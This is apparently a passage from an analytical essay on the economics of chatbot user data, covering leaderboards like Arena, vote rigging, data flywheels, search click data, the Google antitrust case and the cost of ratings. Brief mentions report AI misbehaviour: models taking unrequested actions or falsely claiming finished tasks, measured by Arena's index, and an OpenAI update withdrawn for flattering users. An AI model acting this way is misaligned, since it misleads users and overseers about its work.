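The best evidence that votes can reflect voters' taste comes from OpenAI, where training early versions of GPT-4o on users' choices improved their results much more on Arena than on internal tests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that rankings like Arena's measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. That is too sweeping, because voters can sometimes check an answer, for instance by running code. It is fairer when they can't, as when a voter asks about a drug interaction and will usually judge the answer by how clear and confident it sounds.

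TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) summarises an interview in which Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, argued that tens of millions of real votes make it hard to tune a model to the test. The volume does make it hard to memorise the prompts, apart from those that recur. But a company can still learn what voters like, and more votes won't correct a shared taste for confident answers.

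In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which also measures things that voters may miss. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026), the index tests whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

### Rigging the vote

A high ranking is good publicity, so some people have a reason to cheat. To rig a public ranking, they only need to change a number, while someone who poisons a product's own ratings wants to change what a model tells people.

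*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested vote rigging on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes, so the real site was unaffected. Adding hundreds of false votes, less than 0.1% of the total, could improve a model's position. A small number can be enough because many models have nearly equal scores, like the four that ranked between two copies of the same Cohere model. The most efficient methods also used votes on other models, since each model's rating depends on how its opponents do against other models. A site that checks only the votes on a suspected model would miss those other votes.

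Hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because people and software can often recognise a model by its writing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this. Its authors told Arena about the attack in August 2024 and then helped it develop defences. Arena has used tests to block automated voting, software that looks for malicious users, and limits on votes from each internet address.

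*Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) found that such rankings were still vulnerable. It suggests requiring voters to log in with a verified account, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and preventing people from viewing many comparisons and voting only on those that include their favourite. These measures would make cheating slower and more expensive, although a login would also put off some honest visitors. They work less well against a large group whose members each cast a few false votes among many honest ones.

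A model's supporters can skew a ranking even with honest votes. If the model is unusually good at limericks, they can repeatedly ask for limericks and vote sincerely, and the ranking will give limericks far more weight than most people would. To correct this, a site would have to group votes by subject and decide how much each subject should count.

Paying for votes, as Yupp did, also gives even people who don't care which model wins a reason to open several accounts and click at random. A monthly limit of $50 on each account's earnings makes a second account more attractive.

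### What the labs are paying for

Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. In a January 2026 press release, LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with, and said its paid service measured how models performed for users in fields such as software engineering, law and medicine. Its annualized revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $30 million in December 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put it at $100 million by June. Customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing, so revenue could fall quickly if labs tested fewer models. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

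This growth makes it hard to blame Yupp's failure on agents alone. Agents do make voting harder, because users have to try both programs to compare them, while comparing two recipes takes a minute. But Arena faced the same change and responded by launching Agent Mode in June 2026. Within about a month, Agent Mode was handling five million turns a month, according to Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances.

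Nico suggests that people find comparing models interesting once and then want a single assistant that works. Arena's monthly visitors rose from five million to ten million in the first half of 2026, which is some evidence against this. But new visitors could account for the growth even if most people came only once.

The preference for experts is more plausible. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts annualized revenue at $2 billion for Mercor, which recruits specialists to train and test models, and at $1.5 billion for the data company Scale AI, both at least 15 times Arena's. The comparison exaggerates the difference in demand, because those firms pay their workers out of that revenue and Arena's voters are unpaid. Demand for general online piecework also shows signs of weakening. *Amazon's 'Artificial Artificial Intelligence' Is Being Eaten by AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that Amazon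 stopped accepting new users on Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks, on 30 July 2026. But much of that work was audio transcription and similar tasks that software can now do, so its decline is weak evidence about demand for preferences.

Competition fits the known facts better than the other explanations, but without Yupp's revenue and costs it remains a guess. When Yupp opened, Arena already had two years of votes and the ranking that the industry followed, and a lab that buys one set of general votes has little need for another. A late start did not rule out success. Design Arena, where people vote on AI-made designs, launched in July 2025, a month after Yupp. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that it had reached $60 million in annualized revenue a year later, mostly from a few leading AI labs. Specializing may have helped, since Arena's general votes were a poorer substitute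 for what Design Arena sold.

Arena's revenue is also poor evidence of what a vote is worth as training data. Arena had collected 82 million votes in total by June 2026. Even if all of them had arrived in the past year, $100 million in revenue would come to about $1.20 a vote, compared with roughly one cent for the user's time, so customers must be paying mainly for something other than the votes.

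Labs probably pay Arena in large part to see how their models compare with competitors'. An independent site can measure whether people prefer Claude to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI can't learn from the choices it collects from its own users. Customers and journalists also trust the site's published results more than a company's own claims. A lab with no popular chatbot may instead pay Arena for access to the kind of prompts and votes that OpenAI gets from its own product.

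The evidence therefore suggests that at least a few rich labs want ordinary users' votes for testing models. There is much weaker evidence that labs want votes as a reward in training. Yupp offered its data for both purposes and failed, but it also paid its users, covered every subject and competed with an established rival, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Arena and Design Arena have been selling evaluations for little more than a year, during a boom in AI spending. Their reported revenue combines private tests, analysis and preference data, so it is unclear without a breakdown how much labs pay for votes to train on.

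## Whether more users make a better model

Yupp's investors expected better models to attract more users, whose data would then make the models better still. Many companies make the same claim for chatbots and call the loop a data flywheel. If it works, a company that gives away a chatbot gets training data and also builds a lead that later competitors can't easily match. The economists Hagiu and Wright write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that this reasoning is usually wrong.

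The loop has four steps:

1. More users give the company more useful data.
2. The data improve the model.
3. Users notice the improvement.
4. They switch to the product, or stay with it, because of the improvement.

Even if every step works, the loop may be too weak to matter. Suppose that data grow in proportion to users, that 1% more data lowers the model's error by a%, and that a 1% fall in error brings in b% more users. A company that gains 10% more users for some other reason will then gain about 10 × ab% more through the loop, then 10 × (ab)²%, and so on. If ab is below 1, the total is about

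initial gain / (1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0.5, the initial 10% grows to about 13%. The loop grows without limit, and one company takes the whole market, only if ab is at least 1.

A large company can easily get more data, but not all of it is useful. Another million requests for birthday poems would improve OpenAI's models very little, and the prompts it most needs may come from people who refuse to let their conversations be used for training.

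### Diminishing returns

A simple assumption is that a model's error, like random error, is proportional to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of labels. Under this assumption, a company that goes from 1 million labels to 4 million multiplies its model's error by 4^(−0.5), which halves it. A larger company that adds the same 3 million labels to its existing 100 million multiplies the error by 1.03^(−0.5), or about 0.985, a reduction of only 1.5%.

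The leader's advantage also shrinks as both companies grow. If 1 million labels give a rival an error rate of 10%, 10 million give the leader a rate of 3.2%. Once they have 100 million and 1 billion labels, the rates are 1% and 0.3%. The leader still has ten times as much data, but the gap has shrunk from 6.8 percentage points to 0.7, and few users would notice it. More labels do not reduce systematic errors, such as those caused by a shared taste for flattery.

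However, the calculation assumes that every label helps with the same task, while people ask chatbots about millions of different things. If one message in ten million is about a particular subject, ChatGPT would have received about 1,800 messages a week on it at its July 2025 rate, and a chatbot with a hundredth of the traffic would have received 18. Both companies may have plenty of data on common subjects such as boiling eggs, but only the larger one would have much on the rare subject.

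New tasks also restart the process. When chatbots began to carry out long jobs as agents, old ratings of recipes and cover letters were of little use in judging whether an agent had booked the right flight. The first company with many people using a new feature gets the early labels, which help most.

Labels also go stale when the model or its users change, as Meta found with its social chatbots. Suppose a company collects 10 million labels a month and a fifth of its stock becomes useless each month. Its useful stock will level off at 50 million, when it loses as many labels each month as it collects. A new competitor with equal traffic would have 93% as many after a year. Staleness therefore makes a company's current number of users matter more and an early start matter less.

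### What click data do for a search engine

Economists have studied these questions longest in web search. Search engines record which results people click and use those records to rank results for later users. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries using different shares of its click records, from 0.1% to 100%, without changing its ranking software. People who did not know where the results came from then rated a sample.

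For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were much worse than Google's, and they were still improving when it used all its data. Users typed each rare query only about once a week, but rare queries together made up 74% of traffic.

Because only the data changed, the experiment shows that more data improve results for rare queries. It does not show that Cliqz could have caught up with Google with the same data, since Google may also have had better software for rare queries or a more complete index of the web. Soon after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

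In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a larger search engine, Microsoft's Bing, benefits from data. They followed about 44,000 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how the click-through rate (the share of searches that led to a click) changed as more people searched for each term. To exclude other causes, they counted only changes that came from a new top result.

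Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click-through rate by roughly the same amount. Going from 300 searches to 1,900 added 1.5 percentage points, while an earlier study had found a gain of about two points. The team calculated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

That is a small gain, but it doesn't contradict the Cliqz result. A tiny search engine has received most rare queries only a few times, so it can still double its data on them many times, while Bing has already done most of that doubling. Click-through rate is also a rough measure of quality, because people click on disappointing pages too.

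### Whether searchers notice and switch

Allcott and colleagues also tested the last two steps of the flywheel in an experiment with 2,354 people in the United States. They paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and for part of this group they reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. People who saw the reversed results rated them as less relevant. But Bing's share of users was only 3.4 percentage points lower with the reversed results, a difference that could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as nine points.

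In another group, Google users accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, 46% were still using it. Among those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to do so. Habit and default settings can therefore keep people using a product whether or not it is the best.

The team combined these results in a simulation of the US desktop market. Giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's share at 88.9%, partly because most Google users would never discover that Bing had improved. The feedback from data made the effects of other policies only about 1% larger. In the formula above, this puts ab at about 0.01, far below the level at which one company takes the whole market.

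Allcott and colleagues call the part of their study on data more speculative than the rest. That part extrapolates from new search terms to all searches and leaves out phones. Some of the researchers had worked for Microsoft Research, and one had done litigation consulting for Google.

### The Google case

A federal court gave user data more weight in *United States v. Google*. In 2024 it ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes the court's finding that scale is "the essential raw material" of a search engine. Google had trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. The comparison does not measure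 how much worse Microsoft's search results were.

The court also described a feedback loop that did not depend on users comparing search engines. More searches gave Google better results and more advertising revenue. Google used part of that revenue to pay for default placement, which brought in more searches. It paid Apple $20 billion in 2022. This loop helps explain how data can protect a market leader even if few people switch because of quality. It also means that much of Google's protection came from money and contracts.

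On 2 September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data with "qualified competitors", but declined to make it sell its Chrome browser or to ban its payments for default placement. The competitors would receive a one-time copy of certain data from Google's web index, along with some data on what people search for and click. For five years they could also show Google's results for some queries while they built their own search engines. According to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*, the user data include a detailed log of searches and clicks, and competitors would pay only what it costs Google to supply the data.

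AI companies that plan to compete in search can also qualify. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment in December, requires competitors to prove each year that they still qualify, and names OpenAI among those that should find this easy.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, warned that the judge's order had narrowed the government's proposals so much that data sharing might have little effect. Google objects to sharing any data with AI companies. TechYes' *Google search monopoly ruling appeal* (2026) quotes Google's argument that these companies are already succeeding "without any need to free-ride on Google's success". The argument serves Google's interests, but if it is correct, a company can build a successful AI product without the largest store of search data.

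Both sides have appealed. In May 2026, Mehta refused to pause data sharing during the appeal because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In late October, they were still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the order. If sharing goes ahead, researchers could compare a competitor's results before and after, which would be a better test than any simulation.

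### What carries over to chatbots

Diminishing returns should apply to chatbots as well, but data from rare requests probably matters less than it does in search. A search engine learns from clicks which page suits a particular query, so it needs records of that query or similar ones. A language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before, because it learned about the subject from books and websites. If someone asks how to repair an unusual clock, a good manual in its training data may help the chatbot more than a thousand earlier conversations about that clock.

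Chatbot companies also have more substitutes for user data than search companies do. They can pay specialists to write and judge answers, or train on programming tasks that software can check, whereas a search company would find it hard to hire enough people to click on billions of realistic results. These substitutes work less well for tone or for finding out what people want.

User reactions to chatbots are scarcer than clicks on search results, because searchers click to find what they want, while few chatbot users stop to rate an answer. These reactions are also easier to bias, because a chatbot can write whatever earns approval, while a search engine mostly has to choose among pages that other people wrote.

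The weak response to quality probably carries over, at least for everyday questions. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe would have trouble telling which of two good chatbots is better. Programmers who use an agent all day are more likely to notice, because a worse model slows them down.

### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two ways a company can learn from its customers. Across-user learning pools customers' data to improve the product for everyone, for example by training a model on millions of chats. Within-user learning uses one customer's data to improve the product for that customer, for example by remembering that they are vegetarian.

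Only across-user learning, where data from some users improves the product for others, can give newcomers a reason to choose the most popular product. This may create a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each person as more people use it. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, point out that modern products can improve while customers are still using them. A new user has some reason to join the largest chatbot if other people's chats will improve it next month, but can ignore the improvement and switch later if it will take years to arrive.

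Within-user learning makes a company's existing customers harder for rivals to win over but doesn't help it attract new ones. Suppose a new chatbot is worth 100 points to anyone, and an established one is worth 95 to a newcomer but 105 to someone whose habits it has learned. Existing users will stay with the established chatbot and newcomers will choose the new one, so the established company keeps its customers for a while but doesn't take over the market.

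The two kinds of learning call for different remedies. Sharing pooled data, as in the Google case, could help a rival improve its product for everyone. A regulator could reduce the lock-in from within-user learning by requiring companies to let people take their saved preferences with them. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright argue that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a phone network, and that forced sharing can leave customers worse off. For example, a company that must share its data may have less reason to offer a free product to collect it.

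### Could user data protect the leading AI companies?

Klein and colleagues describe a theory in which user data protect a leader even from a better competitor. Data make each improvement cheaper, so if a small company invents something good, the leader can copy it quickly and at lower cost. Investors foresee this and refuse to fund the small company, so the leader has less reason to improve too. If this theory applied to chatbots, data from OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users would protect it even from a rival with a better training method, because the rival would struggle to raise money.

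According to the court, investors avoided the search market because even a good search engine could not get enough users, but they have invested in AI. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* reports that Mehta's September 2025 ruling called the AI market "highly competitive" and noted many new entrants, including DeepSeek in China and Elon Musk's Grok. The ruling also found that Google's models had no distinct advantage in quality, despite Google's search data.

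The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), doubts that any AI company yet has a lead that others can't match. He wrote that about six organisations had models of roughly equal ability and overtook one another every few weeks. He concedes that user data might be an advantage, but says it is unclear how large, and that established companies such as Google have plenty of their own. He calls a chatbot's memory "stickiness, not a network effect", the same distinction that Hagiu and Wright make.

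Evans also argues that people do not use ChatGPT enough for OpenAI's larger audience to matter much. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. This is a good argument against within-user learning, since a chatbot can't learn much about someone who rarely uses it. It is a weaker argument against across-user learning, because a few messages each from hundreds of millions of people still add up to a large and varied dataset, and Jin and colleagues found that variety helps.

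### Leading models and large audiences

The companies with the most users don't always have the best models, which suggests that user data aren't decisive. Anthropic is the clearest example. Evans observed that its Claude models were regularly at the top of public tests although consumers had hardly heard of them. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in, so its success cannot have depended on a huge supply of consumer data. But it changed that policy partly to improve its models, so it evidently thought the data were useful.

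Meta is the clearest case of a company with a large audience and weaker models. It had chatbots in some of the world's most popular apps and trained on users' prompts and reactions, yet Evans judged in February 2026 that it had fallen behind for the time being. He considered Apple, Amazon and Microsoft behind too, but they are a less useful comparison because buying a phone or ordering a package does not produce conversations to train on.

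OpenAI had both a leading model and the largest audience, as the flywheel predicts. But ChatGPT's initial quality cannot have come from its audience, because the model that attracted its early users had learned from hired trainers. User data may have helped OpenAI stay among the leaders since then, but so may its money and research staff.

These companies differ in many other ways, including how much computing power they can afford, so the comparison can't show how much user data helps. It does show that a company can build a leading general model without a large consumer audience, and that a large audience doesn't guarantee a leading model.

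The last step in the chain, in which people choose a chatbot because its model is better, is probably the weakest. Claude's high scores had not made it popular with consumers, while Evans reported that Google's Gemini and Meta AI were quickly gaining share, even though many in the industry considered Meta's latest model a failure. Evans credited these gains largely to Google's and Meta's ability to put their chatbots in front of people. Meta's A/B tests suggest that quality still affects how much people use a chatbot they already have.

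The idea that more users make a better model is more plausible for a specialised product whose users notice quality and whose developer quickly trains the model on their data. Cursor's coding agent comes close to this, though even Cursor relies heavily on simulated tasks for training.

Evans says the breakthrough most likely to create a real network effect is continuous learning, in which a model would keep learning from its use. It would make the second step faster and might let a model learn from a single correction that today's training would treat as noise. A company with many users could then improve its model in ways its rivals could not match by paying annotators. But people would still have to notice the difference and care enough to switch.

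## What the data are worth and what the free product costs

Even if more users don't lead to a lasting advantage, a free product can still make sense if its data are worth more than they cost. CivAI's *You're still the product* gives a simple version of this argument. Services such as ChatGPT are free because OpenAI uses the data to improve its models, and it can apply better models to work that earns more money. For data alone to pay for a free product, three things have to be true:

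1. The data improve the company's models.
2. No cheaper source would improve them as much.
3. The improvement is worth more than the company spends to get the data.

A company can be right about the first and still lose money, because it may be paying too much for useful data.

### How much the data add

User ratings sometimes add almost nothing. Meta's BlenderBot team gained only 0.4 points of accuracy by adding them to crowdworkers' labels. Ratings can also do harm, as when OpenAI had to withdraw an update that flattered people, and such failures lower the data's value.

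Other product data have done better than the ratings used as a reward in these examples. Training on fresh prompts increased use of Meta's social chatbots, and live training slightly increased the share of Composer's edits that programmers kept. There is therefore good evidence that recent prompts and behaviour closely tied to a task can improve models, but weaker evidence for ratings such as thumbs and hearts.

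Returns also diminish, so a company that already has billions of conversations should decide whether to keep paying for more by estimating what the next million would add, even if the earlier ones helped a great deal.

### What a rating costs

Suppose that serving an answer costs c dollars and that users rate a share q of answers. The company must serve 1/q answers to get one rating, so each rating costs c/q. If a share ε of the ratings flip at random, the company also needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² of them to learn as much as it would from one label without errors. Multiplying the two gives

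cost per clean-equivalent label = c / (q(1 − 2ε)²)

For example, if an answer costs $0.002 and users rate one in 1,000, each rating costs $2. If 30% of ratings are wrong, the company needs 6.25 of them to match the value of one error-free rating, which brings the cost to $12.50.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on computing for free users in 2025, out of more than $8 billion for running its models. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cost of the free tier at about $2.9 billion. If ChatGPT's July 2025 traffic of 18 billion messages a week was typical of the year, users sent about 936 billion messages in 2025.

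The share of messages that came from free users is unknown. If they sent nearly all of them, the lower estimate implies a cost of 0.31 cents per answer. If they sent half, the higher estimate implies 0.85 cents. These figures probably overstate the cost of a short text answer, because they include what OpenAI spends on making images and providing other features.

In the table below, the shares of answers that users rate come from Google's coding chatbot (0.6%) and hearts on Meta's main chatbot (0.1%). The noise rates come from BlenderBot, where crowdworkers disagreed with 21% of users' dislikes and 30% of their likes.

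| | Assumed example | Favourable figures | Unfavourable figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an answer, c | $0.002 | $0.0031 | $0.0085 |
| Share rated, q | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Share of ratings wrong, ε | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| Cost per rating | $2.00 | $0.52 | $8.50 |
| Cost per clean equivalent | $12.50 | $1.50 | $53 |

The range is wide mostly because the share of answers that users rate varies so much. The inputs come from different products, so neither column describes ChatGPT.

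Costs may already have fallen. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that OpenAI's engineers told colleagues they had found a way to more than halve the cost of running existing models. At one point, ChatGPT needed only a couple of hundred Nvidia chips to serve everyone using it without an account, although OpenAI limits how much these users can do. Halving c halves every result in the table.

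### Why a rating is not a preference pair

The noise term in the formula comes from choices between two answers, but a thumbs-up rates only one. A company therefore usually learns less from a single rating than from a comparison with the same error rate.

Building pairs from separate ratings, by giving two users different answers to the same prompt, would be very expensive. If each user rates one answer in 1,000, both will rate in only one case in a million. At $0.004 for the two answers, each rated pair would cost $4,000, and many pairs would contain two thumbs-up, which don't show which answer is better.

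Companies therefore train on single ratings directly. Lambert mentions one algorithm designed for this, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only answers marked good or bad. Such methods make the ratings usable, but the ratings still don't show how one answer compares with another.

A company can also show some users two answers and ask them to choose. If it would have served the first answer anyway, it pays extra only for the second. At $0.002 per answer, with 30% of those users choosing, each choice costs about 0.7 cents. With 30% noise, the equivalent of one noise-free choice costs about four cents, or about 1/300 of $12.50. Much of the difference comes from asking for a choice instead of waiting for a rating. The rest comes from counting only the cost of the second answer instead of the cost of the whole product.

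### Cheaper ways to get the data

User data are worth at most their replacement cost, which is the price of buying equally useful data another way. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and he puts a small contract at $500,000 without saying how many labels it buys. The prices for human labeling below are therefore based on assumptions about time and pay. The prices for AI labeling use OpenAI's October 2026 list prices, as given in Sacra's *OpenAI*: $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6.1 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

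| Source | Work per label | Cost per label | What it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | 3 minutes at $40 an hour | $2.00 | Ratings of everyday answers and tone |
| Expert comparison | 15 minutes at $150 an hour | $37.50 | Users' verdicts on specialised work |
| AI comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,000 tokens read, 200 written | $0.006 | Judgements that follow written rules |
| AI comparison, GPT-6 Luna | 2,000 tokens read, 200 written | $0.0003 | The simplest of those judgements |
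| Automatic check | Running a test | Almost nothing once the task exists | Feedback on sums, code and exact instructions |

Paid labels also contain errors. If annotators are as reliable as those who worked on InstructGPT, a company needs about 2.2 comparisons per clean equivalent, which raises the price of each from $2 to $4.40. Under these assumptions, ratings from the free chatbot in the example cost almost three times as much as paid labels. They cost about a third as much as paid labels with the favourable figures, and about 12 times as much with the unfavourable ones.

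Contract prices also understate the cost of usable data. At $2 each, $500,000 buys 250,000 comparisons, but if the company discards half of them, each usable one costs $4. Lambert also says data vendors tend to favour big customers and well-known companies.

AI feedback is so cheap that its price hardly matters. Even if a quarter of GPT-6.1 Sol's judgements were wrong at random, buying enough of them to match one error-free judgement would cost about 2.4 cents. But AI judges also make systematic errors, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that they often miss what was wrong with an answer when they don't have the user's complaint.

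Automatic checks avoid this difficulty when a task's result can be tested. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must begin with the letter g. A developer asks a model for the poem twice, once with that rule and once without it. The poem that follows the rule becomes the preferred answer without anyone having to read either one.

According to Lambert, many teams that are new to RLHF avoid collecting human preferences and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. He adds that nobody outside the companies knows how much human and AI feedback went into their latest models.

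Substitutes for user data are weakest where a company needs to know what people actually ask and how they respond over time. A prompt that takes an annotator three minutes to write costs $2 at $40 an hour, while a free chatbot collects one with every answer, which costs $0.002 to produce. This thousandfold cost advantage disappears if only one user prompt in 1,000 is new and difficult enough to be useful. Lambert names writing prompts and working on very hard tasks as major remaining uses of paid human labour, so free users evidently do not supply everything developers need.

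Cheaper sources than a free product can replace most user ratings of ordinary answers. They are a weaker substitute for recent prompts, and weakest for A/B tests, which need a live product with real users.

### What OpenAI gives developers for their data

OpenAI gives eligible developers free daily tokens in exchange for letting it use the prompts and answers that pass through their accounts, according to *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. The highest allowance is 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Customers in usage tiers 1 and 2 get a quarter of that.

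List prices give an approximate value. Assume that a developer uses the full allowance and that nine tokens in ten are input. At GPT-5.6 Luna's launch prices of $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the 10 million tokens on smaller models are worth

9 × $1 + 1 × $6 = $15 a day

GPT-6.1 Sol's prices can stand in for those of the larger models, although the offer did not cover GPT-6 models around late August 2026. At those prices, the other million tokens are worth $2.80, which brings the whole allowance to $17.80 a day, or about $6,500 a year.

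That figure may be too high. GPT-6 Luna costs about a tenth as much as GPT-5.6 Luna did at launch. A developer who would otherwise have switched to GPT-6 Luna saves only $1.40 a day on the smaller models, which makes the whole allowance worth $4.20 a day. If an average request and its answer use 2,000 tokens, the allowance covers 5,500 requests a day. OpenAI gives up between 0.08 and 0.32 cents per request at list prices, though its own costs are presumably lower.

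The offer shows that OpenAI is willing to give up something, but not much, for ordinary traffic without ratings. The data could be worth more to OpenAI than the free tokens, since a buyer does not offer more than it has to, or less, since the offer probably also works as marketing. Developers need a positive account balance to use the free tokens, and they pay normal rates once they exceed the limit. Someone who builds a program around OpenAI's models may become a regular customer.

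OpenAI offers separate incentives for more specialised data. Developers who share their evaluations can run up to seven a week for free. Those who share data from reinforcement fine-tuning, in which they train an OpenAI model using their own reward, pay less to use the resulting model. An evaluation contains tasks and a way to grade the answers, so it can save OpenAI from paying experts to do that work. These terms suggest that OpenAI wants good tests as well as more conversations, though they do not give a separate price for either.

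### Who pays for free users

A free chatbot brings its company other benefits besides data. Tom's Guide's *Ever wonder why ChatGPT is free?* describes ChatGPT's free version as a marketing engine that also builds habits and provides feedback. Economists call an expense that supports several products a joint cost. A sawmill, for instance, buys logs that yield both planks and sawdust. No formula can determine how much of each log's price belongs to the sawdust, but the mill can still work out whether bagging and selling it is worthwhile.

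A chatbot company likewise has two decisions to make. Let C be the cost of serving free users, A the profit from advertising to them, S the profit from those who later subscribe, D the value of their data and E the extra cost of collecting, filtering and protecting those data. The company should

collect the data if D > E

keep the product free if A + S + (D − E) > C

The second rule assumes that the company collects data only when it is worthwhile. If A + S is greater than C, the free product would exist without training data, so the data only have to cover E. The product depends on the data to stay free only when advertising and subscriptions fall short of C and the data make up the difference.

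ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to Sacra. The latest count of paying customers is 55 million at the end of March, from a report Zitron cites in *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*. Weekly users averaged about 905 million that quarter, so about 6% paid. The estimate of $4 billion for 2025 comes to roughly $5 for each of the 850 million who didn't pay.

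That estimate is uncertain because companies can record the cost of free users in different places. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI's reported sales and marketing spending for the first half of 2025 included computing for free users. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited accounts that OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing that year. Only $527 million of this went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing. Microsoft received about $6 billion from a separate category, cost of revenue. Either other suppliers provided much of the computing for free users, or OpenAI recorded a good part of its cost outside sales and marketing.

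Spending has also grown. Sacra reports a projected bill of $14.1 billion for inference (running finished models) in 2026. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of inference spending in 2025. If that share still holds in 2026, serving free users will cost between $5.6 billion and $7.1 billion.

Advertising now covers part of the cost of serving free users. OpenAI started showing ads in February 2026 (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). By 31 August, they were bringing in money at an annualized rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers then grew from 20,000 to more than 100,000. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief put the annualized rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3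 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The higher figure may reflect a seasonal peak. A full year at $2 billion would cover roughly a third of the estimated cost of free users, before subtracting the expenses of the advertising business.

OpenAI chooses ads partly by the subject of the current conversation. It can therefore earn money from a prompt about running shoes immediately, even if it never trains on that prompt.

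Subscriptions probably contribute more. If all 55 million paying customers spent $8 a month, the US price of the cheapest plan, they would bring in $5.3 billion a year. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue in October 2025 after the cost of running models for paying users. At that margin, OpenAI would keep $3.7 billion of the subscription revenue. Many subscribers pay $20 or more, but the cheapest plan costs less in some countries, and some people would have subscribed even without a free version.

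The $2 billion from ads and $3.7 billion from subscribers total $5.7 billion, close to the low end of the estimated cost of free users. This comparison shows that the value of the data does not have to cover most of that cost, though it is too rough to show that the free tier pays for itself.

To earn back the full $4 billion from the data at a 70% margin, OpenAI would have needed $5.7 billion in extra sales, or 44% of its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. The same $4 billion would have paid for 8,000 data contracts of the size Lambert describes. If the data had to cover only the extra staff, storage, filtering and legal work they require, and assuming these cost $100 million a year, $143 million in extra sales would be enough, or about 1% of 2025 revenue.

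Serving free users can also take computing capacity away from paying ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that in 2025 OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice because demand was higher than expected. The cost of a free answer is little more than electricity if the chips would otherwise be idle, but when chips are scarce it includes the value of whatever else the company could have done with them.

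OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The company's overall losses do not show whether the free version is worthwhile, because they include other large costs. Research and development alone cost $19.2 billion in 2025, almost five times the higher estimate of what free users cost. By this measure, user data would have repaid the whole cost of the free tier if they had made that research about a fifth more productive. No published experiment shows a gain of that size across a company's research.

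### A general chatbot

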